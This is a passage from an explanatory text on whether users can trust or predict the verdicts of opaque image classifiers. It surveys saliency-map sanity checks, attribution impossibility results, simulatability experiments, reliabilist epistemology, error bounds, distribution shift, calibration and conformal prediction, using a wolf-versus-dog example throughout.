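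Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A heatmap that explains what a network learned should change when the learned weights are erased. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained convolutional network, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. After each stage, they made a new heatmap for the same photograph and compared it with the original heatmap.

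A second test used a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If a method's heatmaps look the same for this network and for one trained on the real labels, the method can't be explaining how pictures relate to their labels.

Plain derivatives of the score and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM one. Their heatmaps hardly changed when every weight was random. The results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a blank image to the picture, depended on how the researchers looked at them. The pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible after several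 stages, and a person could easily have mistaken it for an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of the failing methods looked strikingly similar to that of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness without using a trained network. They also used a one-layer network to show why this can happen. The derivative at a pixel depends on which neurons around it are on, and this pattern differs between edges and uniform areas. Even a network with random weights can therefore produce a heatmap that shows the outline of a wolf, and a person who expects the network to respond to the wolf will find that convincing.

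*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these tests depend on the pictures used. Its experiments used pictures of two things, such as a digit and a shape, and networks trained to name only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the thing that determined the label, and its heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain derivatives both passed this version of the test, so it gives no reason to prefer either method. This weakens the general case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the method's heatmaps are reliable for ordinary photographs, where it had failed.

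Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new vision transformer and takes the change in the heatmaps as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But the change shows only that the heatmaps depend on the model's weights in some way, and they could still highlight the wrong regions.

### What attributions can't reveal

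Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on a family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used. These methods give each pixel a number, its attribution, by comparing the picture with a baseline such as an all-black image. They satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the score for the picture minus the score for the baseline (or the average score, if the baseline is a collection of pictures).
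- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, then each pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.

Two classifiers of one-pixel images show how completeness can mislead. Let the pixel's value be 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Classifier A's score is twice the pixel's value, so it is 1 for the image and 0 for the baseline. Classifier B's score is three times the pixel's value up to 0.4, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls by 2 for every unit the pixel's value increases. B's scores for the image and the baseline are therefore also 1 and 0. By completeness, the pixel's attribution is 1 − 0 = 1 in both classifiers. But if the user brightens the pixel to 0.6, A's score rises to 1.2 and B's falls to 0.8. Because the attribution is the same in both, the user can't predict from it whether the score will rise or fall.

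The theorem extends this to pictures with many pixels, where linearity allows the proof to treat one pixel separately. Take any way in which the score might respond to small changes in a pixel, and any number as its attribution. If the class of possible models is rich enough to contain certain simple functions made of straight pieces, as classes of neural networks normally are, then some model in it has both. (The baseline must also include values outside the range of small changes, which an all-black image usually does.)

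Now suppose the user has a procedure that takes an attribution and answers whether brightening the pixel would raise the score. Call its chance of correctly answering "yes" its sensitivity and its chance of correctly answering "no" its specificity, each measured on the model where it does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so no such procedure is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

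The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be better behaved than classifier B. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a proof and an experiment. They prove that, for one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution is wrong on average between a quarter and a half of the time. For the experiment, they trained ten networks on each of several data sets and tested the methods on 20 examples per data set. For the image data, they sampled ten pixels, varied each pixel's value and recorded how the score changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. Plain derivatives and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, were also close to random guessing, although they could do better on simple tables of data.

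Another possible reply is that hardly anyone wants to know about a single pixel. That seems fair for the experiments, since a user who asks whether the snow or the animal mattered may get a better answer than one who asks about pixel 40,012. But the proof also covers groups of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a more constructive reply. It proves that ordinary attributions fail even for extremely simple functions when several features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can succeed in those cases.

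Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For small enough changes, the plain derivative also gives the right answer. Both methods work well for the cat, because the user has its photograph and can change the muzzle and see what happens. But the results apply only to pictures close to that photograph, and the picture of the wolf isn't close to it.

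### Measuring whether people can predict

A faithful explanation can still be useless to a person, so some researchers test people directly. They measure simulatability, which is how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. Poché and colleagues describe a standard experiment in three phases:

1. Participants learn what the task is, and may receive a general explanation of the model.
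2. In the learning phase, they see examples together with the model's outputs. Some participants also see an explanation of each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, they see new examples with neither outputs nor explanations, and predict what the model's output will be.

The score is the share of predictions that match the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. The last phase has to omit explanations because they can give the answer away, as a heatmap titled "evidence for dog" would.

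These experiments need a comparison group that sees no explanations. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, anyone who recognises the animal in each image can predict 95% of the verdicts by naming it, without knowing anything about the classifier. Some experimenters therefore choose images so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, which reduces the score from naming the animals to 50%.

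The best-known experiment on explanations of image classifications didn't ask people to predict verdicts on new images. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it returned "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. They showed ten of its verdicts to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

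| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped most of the students find the fault. But the same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group looked at the photographs again without explanations, so part of the change may come from a second look. The students also didn't predict any verdicts. Those who mentioned snow probably could have, because the experimenters had built a classifier with a rule that fits in one sentence, but the dog classifier may have no such rule.

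*LIMEtree* (2020) questions how LIME handles the husky photograph. LIME can hide a segment by filling it with its average colour, but a snowy segment filled this way turns off-white and still looks like snow. Hiding it may therefore barely change the classifier's output. Filling segments with black gives different explanations. With all but one segment blacked out, the classifier in this test still gave "Siberian husky" a probability of 59%. The test's labels also included chihuahuas, so its classifier can't have been the one from the original study. The criticism therefore applies to LIME's conclusions about the photograph, not to the fact that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on snow.

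Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with online workers, but neither tested whether people could predict a verdict. In one, 43 workers looked at heatmaps for pictures containing two kinds of object and said which object each heatmap was about. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. In the other, 54 workers compared heatmaps from VGG-16 and a less accurate network, AlexNet, for pictures that both had labelled correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 as more reliable by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Both methods later failed the randomisation tests. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a heatmap can be insensitive to a network's weights but still depend on its architecture. VGG-16 and AlexNet have different architectures, so the workers may have been responding to that difference rather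 than to anything the networks had learned.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used the standard protocol with 1,150 participants. Participants learned about a classifier from pictures, its labels and, in most groups, one of several kinds of heatmap, and then predicted its labels for new pictures. In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it separated families of leaves that beginners can't tell apart. In the third, participants had to work out when an ImageNet classifier would confuse two similar kinds of fox.

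Heatmaps helped with the huskies and the leaves, though some methods helped much more than others, and none helped with the foxes. One plausible reason is that the background and the veins of a leaf are in particular places, so it helps to know where to look, whereas the two foxes differ in ways that a person can't identify from a bright patch on the head. The wolf and the dog seem more like the foxes, unless the classifier relies on the background. Colin and colleagues also found that the usual automatic measures of faithfulness poorly predicted which heatmaps helped people.

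HIVE, which Kim, Meister and colleagues published in 2021, tested whether explanations help people notice wrong verdicts. Nearly 1,000 participants saw explanations from Grad-CAM, from two prototype models (ProtoPNet and ProtoTree) and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches. In one task they judged whether a single verdict was correct, given its explanation. In another they saw explanations for four possible labels and picked the one they thought was right. The explanations made people more inclined to trust verdicts, including wrong ones, and didn't let them reliably tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants' judgments about which parts of pictures were similar also often differed from those of the prototype models. Participants had an explanation for the picture they were judging, whereas the user has none for the wolf until she runs the classifier.

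In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Roland Zimmermann, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested how well people could predict the responses of single neurons, rather than verdicts. Participants studied feature visualisations, which are generated pictures like those in *Zoom In*, and then chose which of two new photographs would make the same neuron respond strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants who instead studied ordinary photographs that made the neuron respond strongly were right 92% of the time.

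A second experiment, in 2021, was harder. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and predicted which square would change the neuron's response more. They were right 60% of the time with no help, 68% with feature visualisations and 66 to 67% with other aids such as ordinary photographs. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses about neurons in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier for people to predict than GoogLeNet, the 2014 network also known as InceptionV1.

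People can learn quite a lot about when a neuron responds, and they learn at least as much from a few good examples as from the specially generated pictures. This is encouraging, but predicting one neuron's response is very different from predicting a verdict that depends on thousands of neurons.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and by 2025 researchers were replacing the participants with language models. The studies described here all use text, so they are evidence about the testing method but not directly about images. In *ConSim*, a language model goes through the same three phases as a human participant. It has to predict the outputs of classifiers that sort biographies by profession, or film reviews and short messages by sentiment or emotion. Poché and colleagues could run 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars,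 and the rankings of the explanation methods were fairly consistent across models.

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, reported that the language models may hardly be using the explanations. They chose the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means that a simulator that always gives the correct label scores 50%. On several data sets, however, language models scored above 70% when they had only the description of the task and the names of the classes. Even if such a model matched every correct output, it must also have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

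0.5·1 + 0.5·0.4 = 0.7

It shared these mistakes before it had learned anything about the classifier. Adding explanations raised the scores of three of the four language models, but only slightly, and most individual predictions stayed the same. The benefit was clearest when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues note that the results don't prove that the models ignored the explanations.

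*ConSim* had replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut. The 2026 paper gets around this with an "explanation" that names the predicted class, for instance by pairing Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". This reveals what the label stands for but nothing about how the classifier works, and it scored higher than every real explanation method. Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a comparison, testing with more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several language models.

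A person could take the same shortcut with images by naming the animal instead of predicting the classifier's verdict. If animals that confuse her also confuse the classifier, she will correctly predict some of its mistakes. An image study is therefore much more informative if it includes a comparison group that sees the same pictures without explanations.

If the dog classifier is a general chatbot, the user can ask it for its reasons. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested such explanations on 50 yes/no questions in text, each with seven alterations. Participants saw a question and a language model's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models acting as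 judges. Averaged over the alterations, a weaker judge gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, since the stronger judge already predicted well without help.

Other research suggests that explanations of this kind often don't reflect how a model reached its answer. Hong and Roth's results show that they can still be useful, perhaps because a model tends to answer related questions in line with the reasons it gives. But an altered question is close to the original, much like a retouched photograph of the cat. An experiment on text can't show whether a chatbot's remarks about the cat would help anyone predict its label for a wolf.

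### Is predicting the same as understanding?

One can object that these experiments measure the wrong thing, because predicting a model isn't the same as understanding it. The language models in the 2026 study matched many of the classifiers' outputs without any information about how the classifiers worked. A person who has seen thousands of verdicts might likewise learn to predict new ones without being able to explain how. Conversely, someone can understand Stein and Raidl's rule from population biology without being able to predict its tenth value.

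Defenders of simulatability can accept all this, since they mainly use simulatability to measure whether an explanation is useful. If people who saw explanations predict new verdicts no better than people who didn't, the explanations gave them nothing they could apply to new images, even if they felt they understood more. Participants in HIVE also trusted explanations of wrong verdicts, which is a reason not to rely on that feeling.

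Experimenters can also make it harder to succeed without understanding, for example by showing the same wolf once on grass and once in snow and asking people to predict both verdicts. Someone who only recognises the animal will give the same answer twice, while someone who understands that the classifier relies on snow will expect the verdict to change. A failure is harder to interpret, because the person may not know the rule or may know it but be unable to do the calculation. Either way, the user has to run the classifier to learn its verdict.

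## When does a test record justify relying on the verdict for a new image?

The user could not predict or assess the verdict "dog" on the trail-camera photograph taken at dusk, which might show a wolf or a husky. She may still have a good reason to believe the verdict if the classifier has been right about many other photographs. People rely on digital thermometers for much the same reason, though few could explain how one works.

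### Justification without tracing the verdict

The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed this idea into process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make one good cup by luck, but the next cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations. On their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a person who believes something because a reliable computation produced it is justified in believing it, even if she can't survey the steps.

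Goldman doesn't require the classifier's user to know that the process is reliable. But Durán and Formanek hold that if she says a test shows the classifier is reliable, she must be able to explain why that kind of test is a good one. Those reasons may need further support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. For the dog classifier, the reasons soon depend on the people who labelled the test photographs, who also make mistakes.

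Durán and Formanek name four sources of reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program carries out the calculation its developers intended, and validation compares its results with the world. A held-out test is a form of validation.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result. Their example compares two simulations of an epidemic, one of which represents individual Italians while the other represents whole populations and the travel between them. Several dog classifiers that agree about the trail-camera photograph would be similar evidence, though much weaker if they all learned from the same pictures.
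- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the same methods.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. He stresses that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs, so a good track record is only evidence of it. He sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, connection to established scientific knowledge, and acceptance by a community that has debated and replicated the results.

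Durán includes the second type because he thinks accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a convolutional network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It reached an AUC of 0.954. The AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive picture than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Durán treats the figure as the share of faces classified correctly, which is a different quantity. He argues that however high the figure is, nobody is justified in inferring from a man's face that he is a criminal, since criminality depends on laws and social circumstances.

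That conclusion seems right, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's own definition, on which an algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. If the network kept its accuracy on new faces, it would be reliable by that definition. The lack of any scientific connection is better treated as a reason to doubt that the accuracy would last, and Durán wonders whether it would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

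Durán also allows that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, though he notes that many of the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched what local clinicians thought best.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that the process that produces a belief includes the person who holds it. In their example, a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. They add that how often a process must be right depends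 on the stakes. An error rate of 5% may be fine for sorting holiday pictures but far too high for a farmer who will shoot the animal if the verdict is "not a dog".

Humphreys raised a different problem. A classifier may make so few mistakes that they hardly change its error rate, yet one of them may be so bad that people should stop considering the classifier reliable. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) grants that this is a serious challenge and tries to answer it. Durán traces such mistakes to an inadequate, incorrect or missing indicator of reliability, and looks for conditions under which a person should suspend or revise her judgement of the algorithm.

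One of his examples is the classifier that labelled a husky a wolf because of the snow. A single mistake like this adds little to the error rate, but it could be very informative, because anyone who finds its cause can expect the same mistake on every husky in snow. Nobody could learn that from the error rate alone.

### What 300 correct verdicts show

Suppose the developers draw 300 photographs at random from some source, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. Its true error rate on that source, p, need not be zero. The chance of 300 correct verdicts in a row is (1 − p)^300, and if p were 1%, this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%. For n correct verdicts and no mistakes,

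p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 300, this gives a bound of 0.99%. The 95% describes the method, meaning that if developers calculated such bounds for many classifiers, each from its own random test, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true error rate.

A simpler version of the formula is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no such complication in 300 operations can say that the risk is probably no higher than 1%, but not that it is zero. They limit the rule to n above 30.

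Now suppose that only 3 of the 300 photographs showed wolves. The classifier labelled those correctly too, but for n = 3 the exact formula gives an upper limit on the error rate for wolves of 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%. A classifier that got 63% of wolves wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all three right. The test therefore supports a strong claim about the classifier's accuracy on photographs from this source in general, but almost no claim about its accuracy on wolves.

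To bring the bound for wolves below 5%, the developers would need 59 photographs of wolves, all labelled correctly. If one photograph in a hundred shows a wolf, they would have to draw about 5,900 photographs at random. Searching for pictures of wolves would be much quicker, but if most of them come from zoos, the new bound applies to wolves in zoos.

The calculation also assumes that the developers didn't use the test photographs to choose between versions of the classifier. If they tried fifty versions and kept the one with the best result, part of that result is probably luck.

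### Which record applies to this photograph?

The trail-camera photograph belongs to many groups at once. Imagine a larger test of 1,000 photographs, in which the classifier made 20 mistakes:

| Group | Photographs tested | Mistakes | Error rate in the test | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2.9% |
| Wolves | 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| Trail-camera photographs | 40 | 8 | 20% | 33% |
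| Trail-camera photographs of wolves | 2 | 0 | 0% | 78% |

If the animal is a wolf, its photograph fits all four rows, whose error rates range from 0 to 20%. Statisticians call choosing among them the reference class problem, which the logician John Venn discussed in 1866. A narrower group resembles the new photograph more closely but contains fewer tested examples. The last row would be the most relevant, but it contains only two photographs, too few to give a reliable error rate.

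Error rates can differ greatly between groups. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. A user who knew only a program's overall accuracy would have greatly underestimated how often it misclassified darker-skinned women.

Reliabilists face the same difficulty, which they call the generality problem, when they say which process produced a belief. The user's process could be "believing this classifier", "believing this classifier about trail-camera photographs" or something narrower, and each may have a different error rate. One statistical proposal was to keep narrowing the description for as long as doing so changes the error rate. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this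 approach either gives no definite answer or counts a process as reliable exactly when the belief it produced is true.

An ordinary dedicated network always gives the same verdict on the same pixels, so the process "running this network on exactly these pixels" is right either every time or never. To know whether that process is reliable, the user would already have to know whether the verdict is correct.

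Another proposal is to count only pictures similar to the new one and verdicts about similar things. This seems closer to what people do, but it again requires deciding what counts as similar. A person may think a trail-camera photo of a wolf resembles a picture of a husky in a garden, while the network may group it with pictures of undergrowth.

A further problem with using the record for wolves is that the user can't tell whether her photograph shows a wolf. If she could, she wouldn't need the classifier. She can only use records for groups that she can recognise without knowing the answer, such as trail-camera photographs, photographs taken at dusk, or photographs that the classifier labelled "dog".

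The difficulty is less severe for someone who cares about thousands of verdicts. Suppose two classifiers have equally good records but disagree on 5% of photographs. If there are only two labels, exactly one classifier is right each time they disagree, so at least one classifier is wrong on at least half of those photographs. Developers can label a sample of them, find which classifier does worse, and correct it. That improves average accuracy, but it doesn't tell the user which classifier is right about her animal.

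### When the pictures change

A test record may also stop applying when the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was tested on. Durán's example of the Ariane 5 rocket shows that this can happen to hand-written software too. The rocket's navigation software included parts that had worked properly on Ariane 4. They still worked as before, but the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity became too large for the space the program reserved for that number. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

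A verdict can become less reliable when the proportions of animals change, even if the pictures of each animal stay the same. Suppose the classifier labels 99% of dogs and 10% of wolves "dog". In a park where 999 of every 1,000 such animals are dogs, a verdict of "dog" is almost always right. In a forest where 900 of every 1,000 are wolves, the classifier labels 99 dogs and 90 wolves "dog", so that verdict is right only 52% of the time (99 out of 189).

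Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. They compared each network's performance on held-out radiographs from the hospitals that supplied its training data with its performance on radiographs from elsewhere. Performance was significantly worse elsewhere in three of five comparisons. The network with the best internal result was trained on radiographs from two of the systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out radiographs from those two systems and 0.815 on radiographs from the third.

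Part of the reason was that the networks could recognise where a radiograph came from. At one of the two hospital systems 34% of the radiographs showed pneumonia, and at the other only 1%. Ranking the radiographs by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could therefore score well on the pooled test by learning to tell the two systems apart, which would not help it detect pneumonia in patients from a third.

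DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar fault in networks that detected COVID-19. In one of their collections, the radiographs of infected patients came from a public online repository and the others from a single hospital. The networks reached an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out radiographs from the same sources, but only 0.7 to 0.8 on radiographs from elsewhere. Heatmaps and artificially altered radiographs suggested that the networks partly relied on text markers near the image's edge and on the position of the patient's shoulders. The held-out test couldn't reveal this because its radiographs had the same markers.

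These networks are old, and most learned from one or two collections. Newer medical models learn from far more varied images, often together with doctors' written reports. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these newer models with board-certified radiologists on chest radiographs from five collections around the world. Such models had matched experts on average, but they missed disease more often than the radiologists did in women and in Black patients, and most often in Black women. The varied training hadn't removed the reference class problem in this case.

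The obvious remedy is to make a new test record where the classifier will be used. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers may use opaque methods to reconstruct images of black holes, but only where other methods independently check the results. Independent checks should also be possible in a forest, which people can visit. Rangers could collect hair near the trail cameras, identify the animals from its DNA, and compare the results with the classifier's verdicts. If all 59 verdicts in a random sample were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for those cameras would be 5%, at least until the season or the equipment changed.

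### When the classifier changes

Developers often respond to such changes by retraining the classifier on newer images. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that retraining creates a further problem, which he calls update opacity. It arises when experts who inspect a model can't say why its current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. He treats it as a kind of inference-opacity that concerns two versions of a model instead of one.

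In his example, a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and receives a diagnosis. After an update, she sees a second patient who is the same in every relevant respect, and the system gives a different diagnosis. The newer diagnosis may be worse, because an update can improve a model overall but make it worse in some cases. Two copies of the same system can also start to give different diagnoses if two hospitals update them separately.

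For the dog classifier, this affects even the known verdicts. The user knows that the version she tried last month labelled the cat "not a dog", but she doesn't know whether the current version would do the same unless she runs it on the cat.

Hatherley thinks the usual remedies don't solve the problem. A heatmap describes only the current version. A published summary of the model's accuracy is usually too general to help with a particular case, and developers often forget to revise it. A new test can show that the model has improved on average. But people learn from experience when to rely on a system, and an update can make that experience misleading. In 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that people and a system together could do worse after an update until the people had adjusted.

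Developers can measure how much an update disturbs things with a compatibility score:

C = (pictures that both versions label correctly) / (pictures that the old version labels correctly)

Suppose the old version is right on 950 of 1,000 test photographs and the new one on 970. The new version's 30 mistakes could all be on photographs that the old one labelled correctly, which would make the compatibility C = 920/950, or about 0.97. Accuracy has risen and compatibility looks high, but if those 30 photographs all show wolves, a user who had learned to rely on the classifier for wolves is now worse off.

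Human experts change their minds too, but Hatherley argues that people can ask an expert why she has changed her advice, and that one update may affect millions of decisions at once. Update opacity may not be a separate obstacle to knowledge, since anyone who understood both versions of a classifier would also understand the change. Its practical importance is clearer, because a test record covers only the version tested, and users often don't know when the version has changed.

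Hatherley also uses the reference class problem against computational reliabilism. If a doctor and a system disagree, the theory suggests following whichever is more reliable. But the system may be more reliable across the whole population while the doctor is more reliable for patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer either comparison.

### Confidence scores and abstention

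It would be better if the software marked the photographs to which its record may not apply. Most classifiers already return a confidence score with each label, such as "dog, 0.9". These scores are calibrated if 90% of the verdicts with a score of 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other score.

Developers measure calibration error by sorting the test photographs into groups with similar confidence. They take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, then average the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If a classifier judges 100 photographs with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, and judges another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.05.

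Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the networks of the time were often overconfident. One network had a calibration error of 16.5% on a collection of small pictures, each with one of a hundred labels. They reduced the error to 1.3% by dividing all the network's scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. With scores of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "not a dog", the usual conversion gives "dog" a probability of e^4/(e^4 + 1), or 0.98. Dividing both scores by 2 first lowers the probability to 0.88 but doesn't change the label, because "dog" still has the higher score.

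In 2021 Minderer and colleagues found that several newer designs, including vision transformers, were much better calibrated without any correction. But Ovadia and colleagues had shown in 2019 that calibration tends to get worse when the pictures change. A correction based on the old pictures may not help with new ones.

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's confidence is accurate only on average. Suppose it assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its verdicts on 1,000 photographs, and 900 of those verdicts are correct. If ten of the photographs show wolves, the classifier could be right about 4 of those and 896 of the others. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that confidence be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Developers can enforce it only for identifiable groups that are large enough to measure, so the classifier's confidence could still be misleading for a handful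 of wolves photographed by trail cameras.

A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low. Suppose it makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 photographs, but only 7 on the 700 where its confidence is above 0.9. If it answers only those 700, its error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and a person has to look at the other 300. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a stated limit with high probability. For an ImageNet classifier that could name five labels per picture, they guaranteed an error rate of 2% while answering almost 60% of the time. The guarantee covers only pictures from the same source as the test. Abstaining also doesn't help if the classifier is confidently wrong about wolves, because it will answer for the photographs where it should abstain.

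### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

Another kind of program estimates how much a new picture differs from the training pictures, rather than how confident the classifier is. Some of these detectors compare the network's internal values for the new picture with those for the training pictures. Others only check whether the scores for all the labels are unusually low. If the estimated difference is too large, the software warns the user or withholds the verdict.

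Such detectors are much better at recognising unfamiliar images that are very different from the training images than ones that are similar, such as a wolf shown to a classifier trained on dogs and cats. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that Zhang, Yang and colleagues published in 2023, tested them on a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. Detection based on the network's confidence alone had an AUC of about 0.85 for clearly different pictures, such as close-ups of textures, and 0.76 for objects that resembled ImageNet's own. One of the strongest methods raised the first figure to about 0.96 but the second only to 0.78.

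In 2025 Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues published OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark for medical images. They tested 24 methods on 14 image collections, grouped around tissue slides, surgical video frames and brain scans. Results from ordinary photographs didn't carry over to these medical images, so a developer can't choose a method for hospital use just because it does best on ImageNet.

Even with a detector whose AUC is 1, the user would still have to judge whether a verdict is correct, because a classifier may label an unfamiliar wolf correctly and mislabel a familiar spaniel. A warning from the detector means that the test record gives little support for the verdict on that image, so the user needs some other reason to believe it.

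### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, works with any classifier, however opaque. It replaces the classifier's single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one.

Developers collect n labelled images that they didn't use for training. For each image they calculate a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means the classifier did worse. They choose an acceptable miss rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. For a new image X, the prediction set C(X) contains every label whose score would be at most q.

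With 99 photographs and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. Suppose q is 0.7. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the classifier gives the cat 0.04 for "dog" and 0.96 for "not a dog", the set contains only "not a dog". If it gives the trail-camera animal 0.62 for "dog" and 0.38 for "not a dog", the set contains both labels, and the user learns that the verdict "dog" is doubtful.

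The guarantee is

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where Y is the correct label. The proof needs only one assumption, that the new photograph and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to come in any of the 100 positions (leaving ties aside), so it is among the lowest 90 with probability 90/100. If it is, its correct label is in the set.

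This probability is an average over all photographs from the source, and also over possible choices of the 99. Suppose 1% of photographs show wolves. If the sets contain the correct label for 91% of the other photographs and for no wolves at all, the overall coverage is

0.99 · 0.91 + 0.01 · 0 ≈ 0.901

The 90% guarantee holds, although every prediction set for a wolf leaves out the correct label.

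Developers could calculate a separate q from wolves alone, but they would need at least nine wolves for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. With only three wolves and α = 0.1, the formula requires the fourth smallest of three scores, which doesn't exist. The method then has to include both labels every time, which is safe but uninformative. The user would also have to know that the new photograph shows a wolf before using the threshold for wolves.

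A classifier with a separate label for wolves avoids that last difficulty. To decide whether "wolf" belongs in the set, the software compares the new picture's score for "wolf" with the scores of known wolves, and does the same for every other label. The guarantee then holds for wolves as a group, whether or not the user recognises one, but it is still an average over wolves in daylight and at dusk. Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in 2019 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual picture unless its sets are too large to be useful.

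If the 99 photographs came from pet owners and the new one came from a trail camera, they aren't exchangeable, and the guarantee no longer applies. Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) showed how to restore it by giving more weight to the earlier photographs that are typical of the new setting. To calculate the weights, the developers need to know how much more common each kind of photograph is in the new setting, and some of the earlier photographs have to resemble the new ones. Pet owners' photographs are unlikely to include anything like a wolf at dusk, so the developers would have to collect some trail-camera pictures for that case.

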